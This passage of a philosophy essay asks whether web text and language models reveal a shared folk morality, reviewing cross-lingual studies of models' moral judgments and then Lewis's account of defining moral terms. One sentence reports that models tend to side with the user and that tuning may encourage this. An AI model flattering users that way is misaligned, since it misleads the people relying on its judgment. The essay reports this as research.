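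These shares also depend on the software that Common Crawl uses to guess the main language of each page. The software recognises 160 languages, so a page in any other language gets the wrong label or none.

Developers then filter the pages to remove spam, duplicates and garbled text, often with fixed rules such as length limits. *DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes a cleaned collection in 2,282 languages, notes that fixed thresholds work inconsistently because average word counts differ between languages. For example, the short trolley stories in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) average 47 words in English and 38 in Swahili, so a rule against texts of under 40 words would keep a typical English story and discard its Swahili translation. *DCAD-2000* uses anomaly detection instead, which avoids fixed limits but might remove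 an unusual sermon along with the spam.

The people who write online are also a narrow group. Researchers often take moral arguments from the discussion site Reddit. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) cites an estimate that 48% of Reddit's traffic comes from the United States and nearly 13% from Britain and Canada. Small-scale societies such as the Hadza and the Yasawans probably appear in web text mainly through what anthropologists have written about them in English.

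### Beliefs, texts and tuned answers

People's writing is an uneven record of their beliefs. They argue online about euthanasia but rarely post that killing a neighbour is wrong. A moral rule that everybody accepts may therefore appear less often than one that divides people, and counting sentences can make a community look more divided than it is. Where people fear punishment or ridicule, they may instead leave their disagreements unwritten.

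A language model's answers can reflect later training as well as the corpus. Developers first train the model to predict words in the corpus, which produces a base model. They then usually tune it, with further training on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, to follow instructions and avoid giving offence. Suppose 60% of the sentences in a corpus that judge euthanasia condemn it and 40% defend it. A base model that has learned these frequencies well will complete "Euthanasia is" with a condemnation about 60% of the time. If developers then tune it to reply that opinions differ, it will do so nearly every time, and nobody could recover the 60% from its answers.

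This is why only base models are direct evidence about the corpus. Even they are imperfect, since a base model may have learned the rarer languages badly, and its completions change with the wording of the prompt. Tuning can also affect the corpus, because people now post text that tuned models wrote. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, paid people to write down the morals of stories and replaced about 12% of the answers because they were suspiciously similar to a model's.

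*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports an early test of BERT, an untuned model that had learned to fill in missing words. The researchers used the model to compute a moral score for each phrase, then compared it with the balance of people's yes and no answers. The scores broadly resembled people's judgments, but the researchers warned that the model's scores depended on its training corpus, just as the human answers depended on the participants' backgrounds.

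Most later studies use tuned models, which are better at answering a question in the requested form. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger or tuned models often matched the moral answers in the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys more closely. Some other models correlated negatively with the surveys. A base model can thus do badly on a questionnaire even if the relevant opinions are in its corpus. A good match is also ambiguous, because survey results are published on the web and a model may have learned them there. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports generally poor matches. Its models treated most topics as more acceptable, and more widely agreed on, than the surveys show, and multilingual models captured cultural differences no better than monolingual ones.

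### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin and colleagues tested 19 models on text versions of the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They wrote 460 short stories in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two options in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. To discourage refusals, they supplied the start of each answer, stopping where the model had to name the group the car should save.

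For each of six factors, such as age and sex, they recorded how often a model chose the side that people tend to favour. They then measured its distance from the human players:

misalignment = √[(h₁ − m₁)² + ... + (h₆ − m₆)²]

Here hᵢ is the share of human choices that went to the favoured side on factor i, and mᵢ is the model's share. The score ranges from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama family, scored below 0.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it tended to choose the same side every time.

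A model can score poorly even if its moral judgments match the majority's. If 75% of people favoured one side on every factor and a model always chose that side, its score would be 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61. That is worse than the scores of the three Llama models, and it would be due entirely to the model leaving out the minority view.

All the models' answers varied by language, but the variation does not look much like variation between cultures. For Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose choices were closest to people's overall, the languages fell into four groups. One included English, Finnish and Chinese, and another included Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur. In the group with Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model sometimes saved animals over humans, which it never did in the other three groups. Georgians, Filipinos and Maltese share no obvious moral tradition that gives extra weight to pets. If the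 model handled these languages less well, its choices would move towards chance, which would have a similar effect. Answers also varied with wording within a language. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each prompt in 14 languages, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 75.9% of cases.

For most models, misalignment had no significant correlation with how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues find this encouraging because it means that speakers of smaller languages are no worse served. But there is so little Luxembourgish text online that the model probably carried over what it had learned from larger languages, so its answers in Luxembourgish are weak evidence of the folk morality in Luxembourgish writing.

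In the same experiment, GPT-3 refused to answer 12.1% of the time, and newer models refused much more often, especially when the choice was between a man and a woman. Jin and colleagues then altered four openly available models to suppress refusals. The altered models refused less and made choices closer to people's, which suggests that tuning had hidden the models' preferences rather than erased them.

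### Disagreement on a Reddit forum

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, can afford to pay for a brother's graduate degree but has two children and would rather not. The data consist of 1,618 such dilemmas from the second half of 2024, with 51,776 human judgments. Russo and colleagues had the stories rewritten so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They then questioned ten models, asking about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, and computed:

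gap = |share of people who find the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that do|

The average gap between models and people was 0.25 for the best single models and 0.22 for a panel that combined several. Models came close to people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel.

Some of this increase follows from arithmetic. If a share c of people take the majority side and a model always takes it too, the gap is 1 − c, which is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. When people are evenly split, a gap of 0.34 means that the model's answers divide about 84 to 16. The models therefore don't always give the same answer, but their answers are far more one-sided than people's.

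The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values. Each group's ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, so the models drew on familiar considerations but relied very heavily on a few of them. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the values models mentioned, compared with 5.5% for people.

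The human judgments in this study are web text of the kind that developers put into corpora, so the study can compare what people write with what tuned models produce unusually directly. People's writing is more divided and more varied, so someone who used a tuned model to learn about the corpus would overestimate how much its writers agree. The match between the models' judgments and people's improved by 64.3% when Russo and colleagues prompted the models with values that people had often raised on similar topics. Tuned models can therefore produce more varied judgments on request, though the prompts supplied much of the variety.

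All of this disagreement comes from one English-language forum. To look for differences between countries, Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and translated each into the main languages of all 14. Three people per story and language then wrote down the story's moral, which gave 588 morals. Readers can draw different morals from the same story. After reading "The Ant and the Grasshopper", for example, one may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have food should share it. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini wrote morals that resembled the human ones and that people often preferred. But the models' morals varied less between languages and expressed a narrower set of values, even though the prompts asked the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

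The morals that people wrote also differed little between languages. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.42 between morals by readers of different languages, and only 0.011 higher between morals by readers of the same language. Most of the variety that the models failed to reproduce was therefore among individuals, much as in the Footbridge case.

### Differences between developers

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 4. A nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The largest difference was for violations of loyalty,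 such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year.

Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and for almost every company the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. If the corpus were the main cause, models from different companies should be more alike, since the companies draw on much of the same web. Kirgis thinks the pattern is consistent with tuning as the cause but does not claim to have shown it. For example, developers train their models to be honest, and honesty often conflicts with loyalty. But companies also select their data differently, so the corpus could still explain part of the pattern.

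Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, also found that among 22 tuned models, the newer ones from most developers were more inclined to follow moral rules such as "Do not kill" in hard cases. When Sauter and Schirmer changed details of the cases, people became 12.2 percentage points more willing to break a rule if the person affected was, for example, a relative instead of a stranger, and 8.3 points more willing if the description spelled out the benefits. Most models responded more strongly to the benefits. Using tuned models as a guide to the corpus might therefore lead a reader to underestimate the weight people give to family ties.

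### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers have firmly established that models' moral judgments vary with the language of the prompt. Li and colleagues asked where the variation comes from. In one of their cases, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story and its reasoning were both in English, and sided with them when both were in Chinese.

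To separate the two influences, Li and colleagues also had models reason in Chinese about English stories and in English about Chinese ones. Nine models completed all four combinations, on 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Let Y(E, C) be the percentage of narrators whom a model finds in the wrong when the story is in English and the reasoning in Chinese. The effect of the reasoning language is then:

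½ × ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| )

The effect of the story's language is calculated the same way, with the roles of the two languages swapped. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the percentage by 7.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the story's language. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were nearly the same.

These net changes hide many individual reversals. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. Reversals from changing the story's language must therefore have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, while reasoning in Chinese mostly made verdicts more lenient.

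Li and colleagues also estimated which considerations lay behind each model's verdicts, using the equation

log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ...

where P is the probability that the model finds the narrator in the wrong, and each x measures how prominent a consideration such as care or loyalty is in the story. The order of the β coefficients hardly changed between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The main change was in β₀, the model's general severity. This is the pattern of the trolley cases again: a shared ranking with different thresholds.

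The study establishes that the language of a tuned model's reasoning affects its verdicts, but leaves open whether a similar difference between Chinese and English texts is the reason. Most of the models were more lenient than people whichever language they used. In the tests where story and reasoning were in the same language, they found the narrator in the wrong in 39.6% of the Reddit dilemmas, compared with 53.6% for people. Other researchers have found that models tend to side with the user, which tuning can encourage. The models' reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as their reasoning in English, and shorter explanations tended to go with lenient verdicts.

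One incidental finding was that the Reddit stories involving authority were mostly about families, while the Chinese ones were mostly about institutions. Treating obedience to parents and loyalty to institutions as two considerations predicted the verdicts better than treating them as one. A functionalist who replaced "authority" with a single variable might be merging two notions that affect moral judgment differently.

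### Do judgments follow institutions?

Where officials are corrupt, people may come to see a bribe or an unpaid tax as excusable, and their writing may reflect this. If so, a model should be more tolerant of bribery in Bengali than in Danish. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this idea on six models and nine languages in two studies with preregistered hypotheses. For each of the 36 pairs of languages, he measured the difference in the models' moral ratings and the difference between the two language communities on indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. He then tested whether the two differences rose together more than they would if the languages were shuffled at random.

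The first study, with 48,128 ratings, supported none of Powdthavee's hypotheses. Its prompts had named the institutional problem, as in a question about an informal payment to an official. He suspected that such words trigger a standard response that tuning has taught the models to give in every language, so in the second study he added versions in which the problem was present but not named.

Ratings varied more between languages for these ambiguous cases than for dilemmas about private matters such as deceiving a friend (p = 0.007). But the main planned comparison, between ambiguous and openly described cases, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The correlation between moral and institutional distance in the ambiguous cases was 0.158, which was also not significant (p = 0.206). It rose to 0.517 (p = 0.033) only when Powdthavee excluded Chinese after seeing the data.

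Powdthavee justifies excluding Mandarin by citing findings that models answering in it express values closer to Western than to Chinese opinion, and that Chinese developers moderate answers about politically sensitive subjects. But he could have dropped any of nine languages, and it is easier to find a good reason for dropping one after seeing that it spoils the correlation. He treats the result as a hypothesis for a new study. The differences between languages were also small, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on a five-point scale even in the most variable ambiguous case. Answers varied least in two cases about favouring relatives over better-qualified people, although one might have expected the importance of kinship to differ a great deal.

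If tuning suppresses differences in the text, they should be larger in base models. Researchers could test this directly by giving Powdthavee's ambiguous and openly described cases to a base model and its tuned version.

### Moral directions inside untuned models

Reblitz-Richardson avoids the problem of tuning by looking inside base models, mainly two small OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Such a model represents a sentence as a list of 2,048 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. For each of six moral notions (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched in length and topic. A simple classifier, called a probe, then found the direction in the space that best separates the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

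The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives the average cosine over all pairs in each set of six.

| Set of six directions | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | about 0 | 90° |
| Six non-moral features, each with its own matched sentences | 0.013 | 89° |
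| Six moral notions, each with its own matched sentences | 0.26 | 75° |
| Six non-moral features, all compared with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 | 58° |

The last row is a check on the method. Comparing everything with the same neutral sentences creates a large artificial overlap, which the matched sentences are meant to remove. With matched sentences, the moral notions still overlap, but the non-moral features no longer do.

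To see what 0.26 means, suppose that each moral direction dᵢ combines a part s that all six share with a part uᵢ of its own:

dᵢ = √c · s + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

If s and the uᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between any two directions is c. With c = 0.26, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared by all six notions, and the rest is specific to that direction's notion.

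This overlap develops while the model learns to predict text. The average cosine was 0.06 before training, reached 0.34 after 5,000 steps and then fell slowly to 0.29. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* likewise reports that a separation between foundations emerges before tuning. Tuning therefore cannot be the source of the structure, so this is the most direct evidence available about the corpus.

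The structure does not match the two clusters in American questionnaire answers, which separate care from sanctity. Care and sanctity were the most stable pair, grouping together in 10 of the smaller model's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the statistics of the corpus, since texts about both notions concern protecting something vulnerable. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the geometry, and counting how often the two vocabularies occur together in the training text would test it better. The evidence against the American division is also weak, because six notions can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have given a p-value below 0.10.

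A tuned model, Claude, generated the sentences from handwritten examples, so they may reflect how that model tends to express care or loyalty. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with 30 of the human-written descriptions that Kirgis also used. The six directions again overlapped, but the two sets of sentences gave different directions for the same notion, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. By the same method, different notions within the original set had an average cosine of 0.41. The direction for care was thus closer to the directions for other notions in its own set than to the direction for care in the other set. These estimates are noisy because there were only five descriptions per notion, but the result is a reason not to treat any one direction as the concept of care in the corpus.

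### One theory or one topic?

A shared topic would produce a shared component even if there were no single folk morality. Similarly, sentences about football, cricket and tennis share something that sentences about the weather lack, although the three sports have different rules.

The comparison with non-moral features does not show whether the moral features share a theory or only a topic. The non-moral features were sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and subject matter, which have little to do with one another. Their low overlap of 0.013 shows only that care and loyalty have more in common than tense and sentiment do. Separating a theory from a topic would require a comparison with six concepts from a single non-moral field, such as six sports. If their overlap were also about 0.26, the overlap among the moral features would not be special to morality. Reblitz-Richardson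 mentions another missing comparison, with sentences that are emotionally charged but not moral.

The probes also distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, but not right from wrong. A vegetarian who calls slaughter cruel and a butcher who calls it humane are both writing about care. Texts from two communities with opposite views of what counts as cruel could therefore produce the same probe direction.

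Internal role clauses, which relate moral notions to one another, are missing as well. If an act is obligatory, it is also permissible, but the reverse does not hold. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can show that a model associates two notions but not that one follows from the other.

The geometry also doesn't show how the notions weigh against each other. Reblitz-Richardson found directions for 15 kinds of dilemma, such as care against authority, as when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two notions in conflict accounted for only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for uninvolved pairs. Most of the rest probably reflects how people write about conflicts, and none of it shows which consideration should take priority.

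Finally, the method finds one direction per notion for the whole model, so it could not have detected several moralities even if the corpus contained them. A better test would use sentences from different communities about the same acts, labeled with each community's verdicts. Researchers could find the direction that separates right from wrong in one community's sentences and test whether it also correctly sorts the other's. If it did, the two communities would probably share many input clauses. If only the direction that separates moral from neutral sentences worked for both, the result would show that they share a topic, but not that they agree about it.

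## Whether the points everyone shares would fix a definite meaning

Suppose researchers had found in the corpus a list of clauses about right and wrong that nearly every community accepts. A functionalist could Ramsify this common core and leave out everything else. As Robinson describes the reasoning, the core marks out a concept that everybody shares, and all other moral judgments are peripheral. Whether a peripheral judgment is correct depends on what follows from the core together with the facts.

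Defining moral terms only by the points everyone shares is attractive because people who dispute the other points would still be talking about the same thing, and could be mistaken about it. Suppose everyone in Lewis's drawing room accepts enough of the detective's story to single out Plum as X. If one guest adds that X is left-handed and another denies it, they disagree about Plum, and one of them is wrong. Similarly, if the shared points singled out one property as wrongness, a community that permits euthanasia and one that forbids it would disagree about whether euthanasia has that property. They could still mean the same thing by "wrong", because their opinions about euthanasia would not help to define it.

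In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, Lewis suggests that when a theory T is only nearly true, a slightly weaker theory T′ may be the one that introduces its terms. The rest of T then consists of further hypotheses, stated in terms that already have a meaning. On the common-core reading, the core is T′, and each community's morality is the core plus some hypotheses of its own.

"Nearly every community" is not a precise standard, so it will be unclear whether some clauses belong to the core. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) argues that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms, but that this normally does no harm, because the terms refer to the same things either way. If the core has the same realizer with or without a clause about lying, nobody has to decide whether the clause belongs. But this works only if the core still has a single realizer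 without any of the doubtful clauses.

### Counting the candidates

Assume that the core is at least consistent, which Loeb's incoherence argument puts in question. Let it contain clauses that condemn murder for money and stealing from a neighbour, and a clause that permits feeding one's children. It has no clause about euthanasia, eating meat, or lying to spare someone grief. Each of these three types of act may count as wrong or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the list of wrong acts, and all eight agree with the core. The extension of "wrong" is the set of acts to which the word applies. With k open types of act, the number of possible extensions is

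2ᵏ

so ten open types leave 1,024. The same arithmetic earlier turned ten unresolved questions into 1,024 moral communities. Here it counts candidates for the meaning of a single word that everybody shares.

On Lewis's view, properties are so plentiful that there is one for every extension, even when the list of acts looks arbitrary. *Reduction of Mind* (1994) considers a picture made of a million pixels, each either light or dark. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible pictures, and any set of them corresponds to a property that a picture can have, so the number of these properties is 2 raised to that number. Having a property for each of 1,024 lists of acts requires far fewer. The count of 1,024 also assumes that the core's other clauses fit every candidate. People tend to avoid what they believe to be wrong, for example, but such a loose link to motivation probably excludes few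 candidates.

### Principles and weights

General principles can quickly reduce the number of extensions. If a clause in the core requires two open types of act to be either both wrong or both not wrong, it halves the number. Five such clauses, which sort ten types into five pairs, leave 2⁵ = 32. A weaker clause might allow one act in a pair to be wrong only if the other is too. That excludes one of the four combinations for the pair, so five such clauses leave 3⁵ = 243.

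A shared ranking narrows the possible meanings much further. If everyone ranks the ten types from least to most bad and accepts that anything worse than a wrong act is also wrong, the only remaining question is where wrongness begins, which has 11 possible answers. In the trolley cases, for example, acceptance fell in the same order, from Switch to Loop to Footbridge, in all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues studied. If the core contains that ranking, only four of the eight possible extensions remain: none of the acts is wrong, only Footbridge is, Footbridge and Loop are, or all three are.

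However, most acts differ in more than one respect, and then their ranking depends on how much weight each respect gets. Without weights for honesty and for sparing people grief, the core implies that a more dishonest lie is worse than another if it spares no more grief. If it spares more, the order stays open.

It is possible to calculate how many extensions this allows. Suppose that an act is wrong when the considerations against it, multiplied by their weights, add up to more than the considerations in its favour. With two considerations, only the ratio of the weights matters. Each open type of act has one ratio at which the verdict on it changes, so ten types divide the possible ratios into 11 ranges. With three considerations, two ratios matter, so each weighting is a point on a plane. Each type of act draws a line across the plane, with the weightings that make it wrong on one side.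 Ten lines can cut a plane into at most 56 regions. In general, k open types and m considerations allow up to

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + ... + C(k, m − 1)

extensions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k.

| Considerations with open weights | Most extensions that ten open types allow |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 |
| 5 | 386 |
| 7 | 848 |
| 11 or more | 1,024 |

Curry and colleagues looked for seven cooperative rules in the ethnographic record. With seven considerations, leaving the weights open can restore more than four fifths of the original 1,024.

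These are upper limits, because real communities don't use every possible weighting. Suppose they all give honesty 1 to 1.2 times the weight of sparing grief. A lie that involves one unit of dishonesty is wrong for everyone if it spares less than 1 unit of grief, and acceptable to everyone if it spares more than 1.2. Communities can disagree only about the lies in between. But the weights people showed in the Moral Machine vary more than this. For instance, the effect of crossing the road legally was nearly twice as large in some countries as in others.

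### Lewis's two answers

The terms of a theory with several realizers refer to nothing under Lewis's original rule. Applied to the core, the rule implies that no act is wrong, not even murder. But Lewis devised it for scientific theories, and his reason for it does not easily apply to morality. He thought that scientists could reasonably hope to find theories with one realizer, and could therefore treat theories with several as failures. He conceded that if multiple realization were inevitable, we could not dismiss the theories that have it.

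He also proposed testing the rule by finding out what people would say if they believed that a theory had several realizers. If they would call the theory false, Lewis is right about its terms. If they would call it true, Rudolf Carnap's account is better. In that account, the terms name the members of some realizer or other, without specifying which. Nobody has run this test on folk morality, but it is hard to imagine that people would conclude that there is nothing wrong with murder if they learned that eight properties fit their shared beliefs about wrongness.

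By 1994 Lewis had changed his mind and thought it might be better, at least sometimes, to call a name ambiguous when it has two equally good candidates. He leaned towards saying the same of "the moon of Mars". He still held that a thing can deserve a name it fits imperfectly, but added that nobody has settled how good the fit must be, so there are borderline cases. He supposed it was indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from a discarded chemical theory, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

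Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, applies this tolerance to a folk theory. Because nobody has written down the theory of colour, there is no sharp way to tell which claims are essential to it, which are provisional and which are not part of it, and Lewis does not think a hidden fact settles the matter. Speakers may therefore have left the meanings of their colour words partly undecided, which he considers harmless within limits. He is confident that colour words fall within those limits because he is more certain that things have colours than he could be of any philosophical argument to the contrary. Someone could likewise be more certain that murder is wrong than of any argument against it, but could hardly claim that certainty about euthanasia.

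Smith (1989) describes a similar choice in ethics for the case where nothing fits a moral word exactly. He analyses a right act as one that the agent would desire to do after reasoning from valid principles, such as a principle that makes relieving other people's pain desirable. If no such principles are valid, every judgment that an act is right is strictly false. Smith points out that we could still decide that rightness is not everything we thought it was, and go on using the word in a revised sense.

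Robinson describes what living with an ambiguous word would be like. If "water" had turned out not to name any one natural kind, we would probably have kept using it for various substances that roughly fit our beliefs about water. People could then sometimes legitimately say "you may call this water, but I don't". "Sofa" already works this way, since some speakers require a sofa to have arms and a back while others count a divan as one. But someone who says "you may call euthanasia wrong, but I don't" is usually taking a side in a dispute rather than accepting both usages.

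### Verdicts on which every candidate agrees

People can say true things with an ambiguous word as long as the ambiguity doesn't affect whether those things are true. A method called supervaluation makes this precise by counting a sentence as true if it is true on every candidate meaning, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The table applies this method to some moral claims. Its entries rely on a guess about what the core contains, based on evidence from surveys, experiments and ethnography.

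| Claim | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a person for money is wrong | True | Even the Beijing students who would not call killing "immoral" called it wrong |
| Stealing from a neighbour is wrong | Probably true | Respect for property appears in 54 of 60 societies |
| Stealing an enemy's cattle is wrong | No answer | Bedouin took pride in it |
| Hitting someone in self-defence is less bad than hitting someone unprovoked | True | People in all ten societies tested made this distinction |
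| Pushing a man off the footbridge is worse than diverting the trolley | True | Acceptance had the same order in all 42 countries |
| Pushing him is wrong | No answer | On average, 51% endorsed it |
| Poisoning a well by accident is much less bad than doing it on purpose | No answer | The Himba, the Hadza and the Yasawans made little or no distinction |
| Euthanasia is wrong | No answer | Countries differ and have moved further apart |

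The core yields the true verdicts only if its clauses are fairly specific. If its only clause were that killing is typically wrong, it would not settle whether killing for money is wrong, because a candidate meaning could exempt those killings and still make most killings wrong.

So supervaluation returns only the clauses already in the core and whatever follows from them and the facts. Some disputed opinions can still be mistaken. If the core forbids killing people who have harmed nobody, villagers who kill an innocent woman as a witch have done something wrong by a standard they accept. But an opinion consistent with both the core and the facts can't be mistaken. The core therefore fails at its purpose, which was to give the two sides of the euthanasia dispute a common subject to disagree about.

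Supervaluation also has the odd consequence that the sentence "euthanasia is either wrong or not wrong" is true although neither half of it is true. The whole sentence is true because every candidate meaning of "wrong" either includes euthanasia or excludes it. People on both sides of the dispute would accept the sentence, but they would take it to mean that one side is right.

The best reply comes from Lewis's remarks on vagueness. He observes that the line between simmering and boiling is vague, but nobody concludes that boiling is unreal. And when a simple classification has no definite answer, a subtler one does. It may be indeterminate whether you love someone but definite that you are in a certain equivocal state of mind. Likewise, it could be definite that a particular act of euthanasia ends a life, respects the patient's choice, and counts as wrong on some candidate meanings but not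 on others. This is worth knowing, but a doctor whose patient asks to die has to either help or refuse, and so can't leave the question open the way a cook can leave open whether the soup is boiling.

The example of slavery shows that the result depends on which communities count. Many past societies permitted slavery, and some left written defences of it. If those societies help to determine the core, the question of whether slavery is wrong has no answer. Excluding them would restore the verdict that it is wrong, but the functionalist needs a reason to do so. The reason cannot be that they were wrong about slavery, because the core is supposed to establish what "wrong" means.

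### Letting the more natural property win

A functionalist could look for something in the world that favours one candidate, instead of putting the open clauses to a vote. Some candidates are plainly too contrived. Nobody who says "wrong" means a property that murder has on every day except Tuesday, even if no clause in the core mentions Tuesdays. Lewis's notion of naturalness explains why some candidates are more contrived than others. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones, whose instances are exactly alike in some respect. At the other extreme is the property of being "a club or a tub or a pub", which Lewis calls an unnatural gerrymander.

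Reference magnetism is the view that a word refers to the most natural of the properties that fit its use well enough. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) explains its place in Lewis's theory of interpretation, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson have used it to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. Suppose we score how well each property fits a community's use of "obligatory". On Earth, F scores 0.9 and G scores 0.8, and in Kano's world the scores are reversed, so on fit alone Sonya's word refers to F and Kano's to G. If F is the more natural property and gets a bonus of 0.2 for it, F scores 1.1 to G's 0.8 on Earth and 1.0 to G's 0.9 in Kano's world. Both words then refer to F, and Kano is mistaken if he denies that giving to charity has it.

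With a bonus of only 0.05, F would still have lost in Kano's world, by 0.85 to 0.9. But the candidate meanings for the common core all fit it equally well, so even a slight difference in naturalness is enough to choose between them.

Naturalness easily rules out the Tuesday candidate, but the serious candidates are harder to separate. Lewis's fundamental properties are those of physics, such as mass and charge. A definition of suffering or of promise-breaking in those terms would be extremely long, and there is no obvious reason for one to be shorter than the other. Williams discusses three ways to make reference magnetism more credible, which he calls macronaturalism, comparative naturalism and parochial eligibility. If a property's eligibility is parochial, meaning that it depends on a particular group's outlook, communities with different outlooks could have different magnets, and "wrong"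 might again refer to different things.

A further objection is that even if one candidate is the most natural, it is unclear why anyone should care. It comes from *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026), a discussion of Timothy Williamson's 2025 book. Williamson had earlier warned that folk morality might have more than one realizer. Clarke-Doane reports that, on Williamson's view, two groups could use their evaluative words for different properties and both express truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion. The groups might still disagree about whose distinction is more natural.

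Clarke-Doane accepts this as a point about truth and reference, but he thinks it leaves open what to do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to refer to a more natural property, because all the foods it likes contain a certain chemical element. It would be absurd to conclude that this community has better taste.

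His general argument concerns a traveller who knows both the moral facts and the corresponding facts on Moral Twin Earth. Here "ought*" stands for the Moral Twin Earth counterpart of "ought".

1. Suppose that the traveller ought to kill one person to save five, but ought* not to.
2. The traveller knows both facts and still has to decide which of them to act on.
3. Suppose someone adds that "ought" refers to the more natural property. Either naturalness is a normative notion or it isn't.
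4. If it isn't, it has no bearing on what to do.
5. If it is, the other world has its own counterpart, naturalness*, and what the traveller ought* to do comes out ahead on that measure. The traveller now has to choose between naturalness and naturalness*.

Clarke-Doane concludes that even someone who knew everything about what words refer to could not make the traveller's decision. He considers the reply that knowing what one ought to do simply is settling what to do. He answers that if "settling" describes a factual relation, that relation will have a counterpart too. If it instead expresses a commitment, then the commitment, not a fact, answers the question of what to do.

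The functionalist's best reply is that none of this concerns meaning. Clarke-Doane allows that "ought" may have a single referent, and says his point applies to any theory on which moral sentences state facts. So the argument does not refute reference magnetism, but it does challenge the way a functionalist would use it. Jackson and Pettit argued that if utilitarians could show that their theory satisfied the clauses of folk morality on reflection, nothing would be left to argue about. But if someone showed that euthanasia has the most natural property that fits the core, its defenders would still have plenty to argue about. They could reasonably question whether the length of a physical definition is relevant to how a dying patient should be treated.

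Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, offers a different explanation of why the concept of wrongness would keep the same referent when people's moral views differ. He derives this stability from a theory of how to interpret people's thoughts and from assumptions about what is in fact right and wrong. His account does not make moral disputes depend on physics, but it raises a serious problem for someone working from a corpus. Ramsifying was supposed to define moral words without using any, but on this account one needs some moral premises to say what "wrong" refers to.

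### Adding the reflection that a corpus lacks

Jackson's own remedy is to Ramsify mature folk morality, which would presumably contain clauses about many of the questions that the core leaves open. A corpus of present opinion contains arguments but not that mature theory. A language model trained on those arguments could continue the debate, but if it continues them the way people usually write, it is predicting what people would say next, which may differ from what they would say if they reasoned well.

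Waiting for the debate to finish would not solve the problem either. Robinson points out that moral debate could end in a "bogus" mature folk morality, one different from what proper reflection would have produced. One side might win because it controlled the schools. A corpus from the end of the debate would contain the winning theory whether or not proper reflection would have produced it. To tell whether it would have, the functionalist needs standards for good reflection, and people may not share those standards.

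*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) raises the more basic objection that a purely procedural ideal of reflection, which requires people to make their views coherent but favours no particular moral conclusion, is too weak to bring all possible agents to the same view. Several moral views are coherent, and which one people reach depends on where they start. In the ranked cases, for example, coherence with a shared ranking reduces 1,024 extensions to 11 but cannot narrow them further. One could also require people to respond to the considerations that really matter, but applying that requirement means knowing which considerations those are, which is part of what the different views disagree about.

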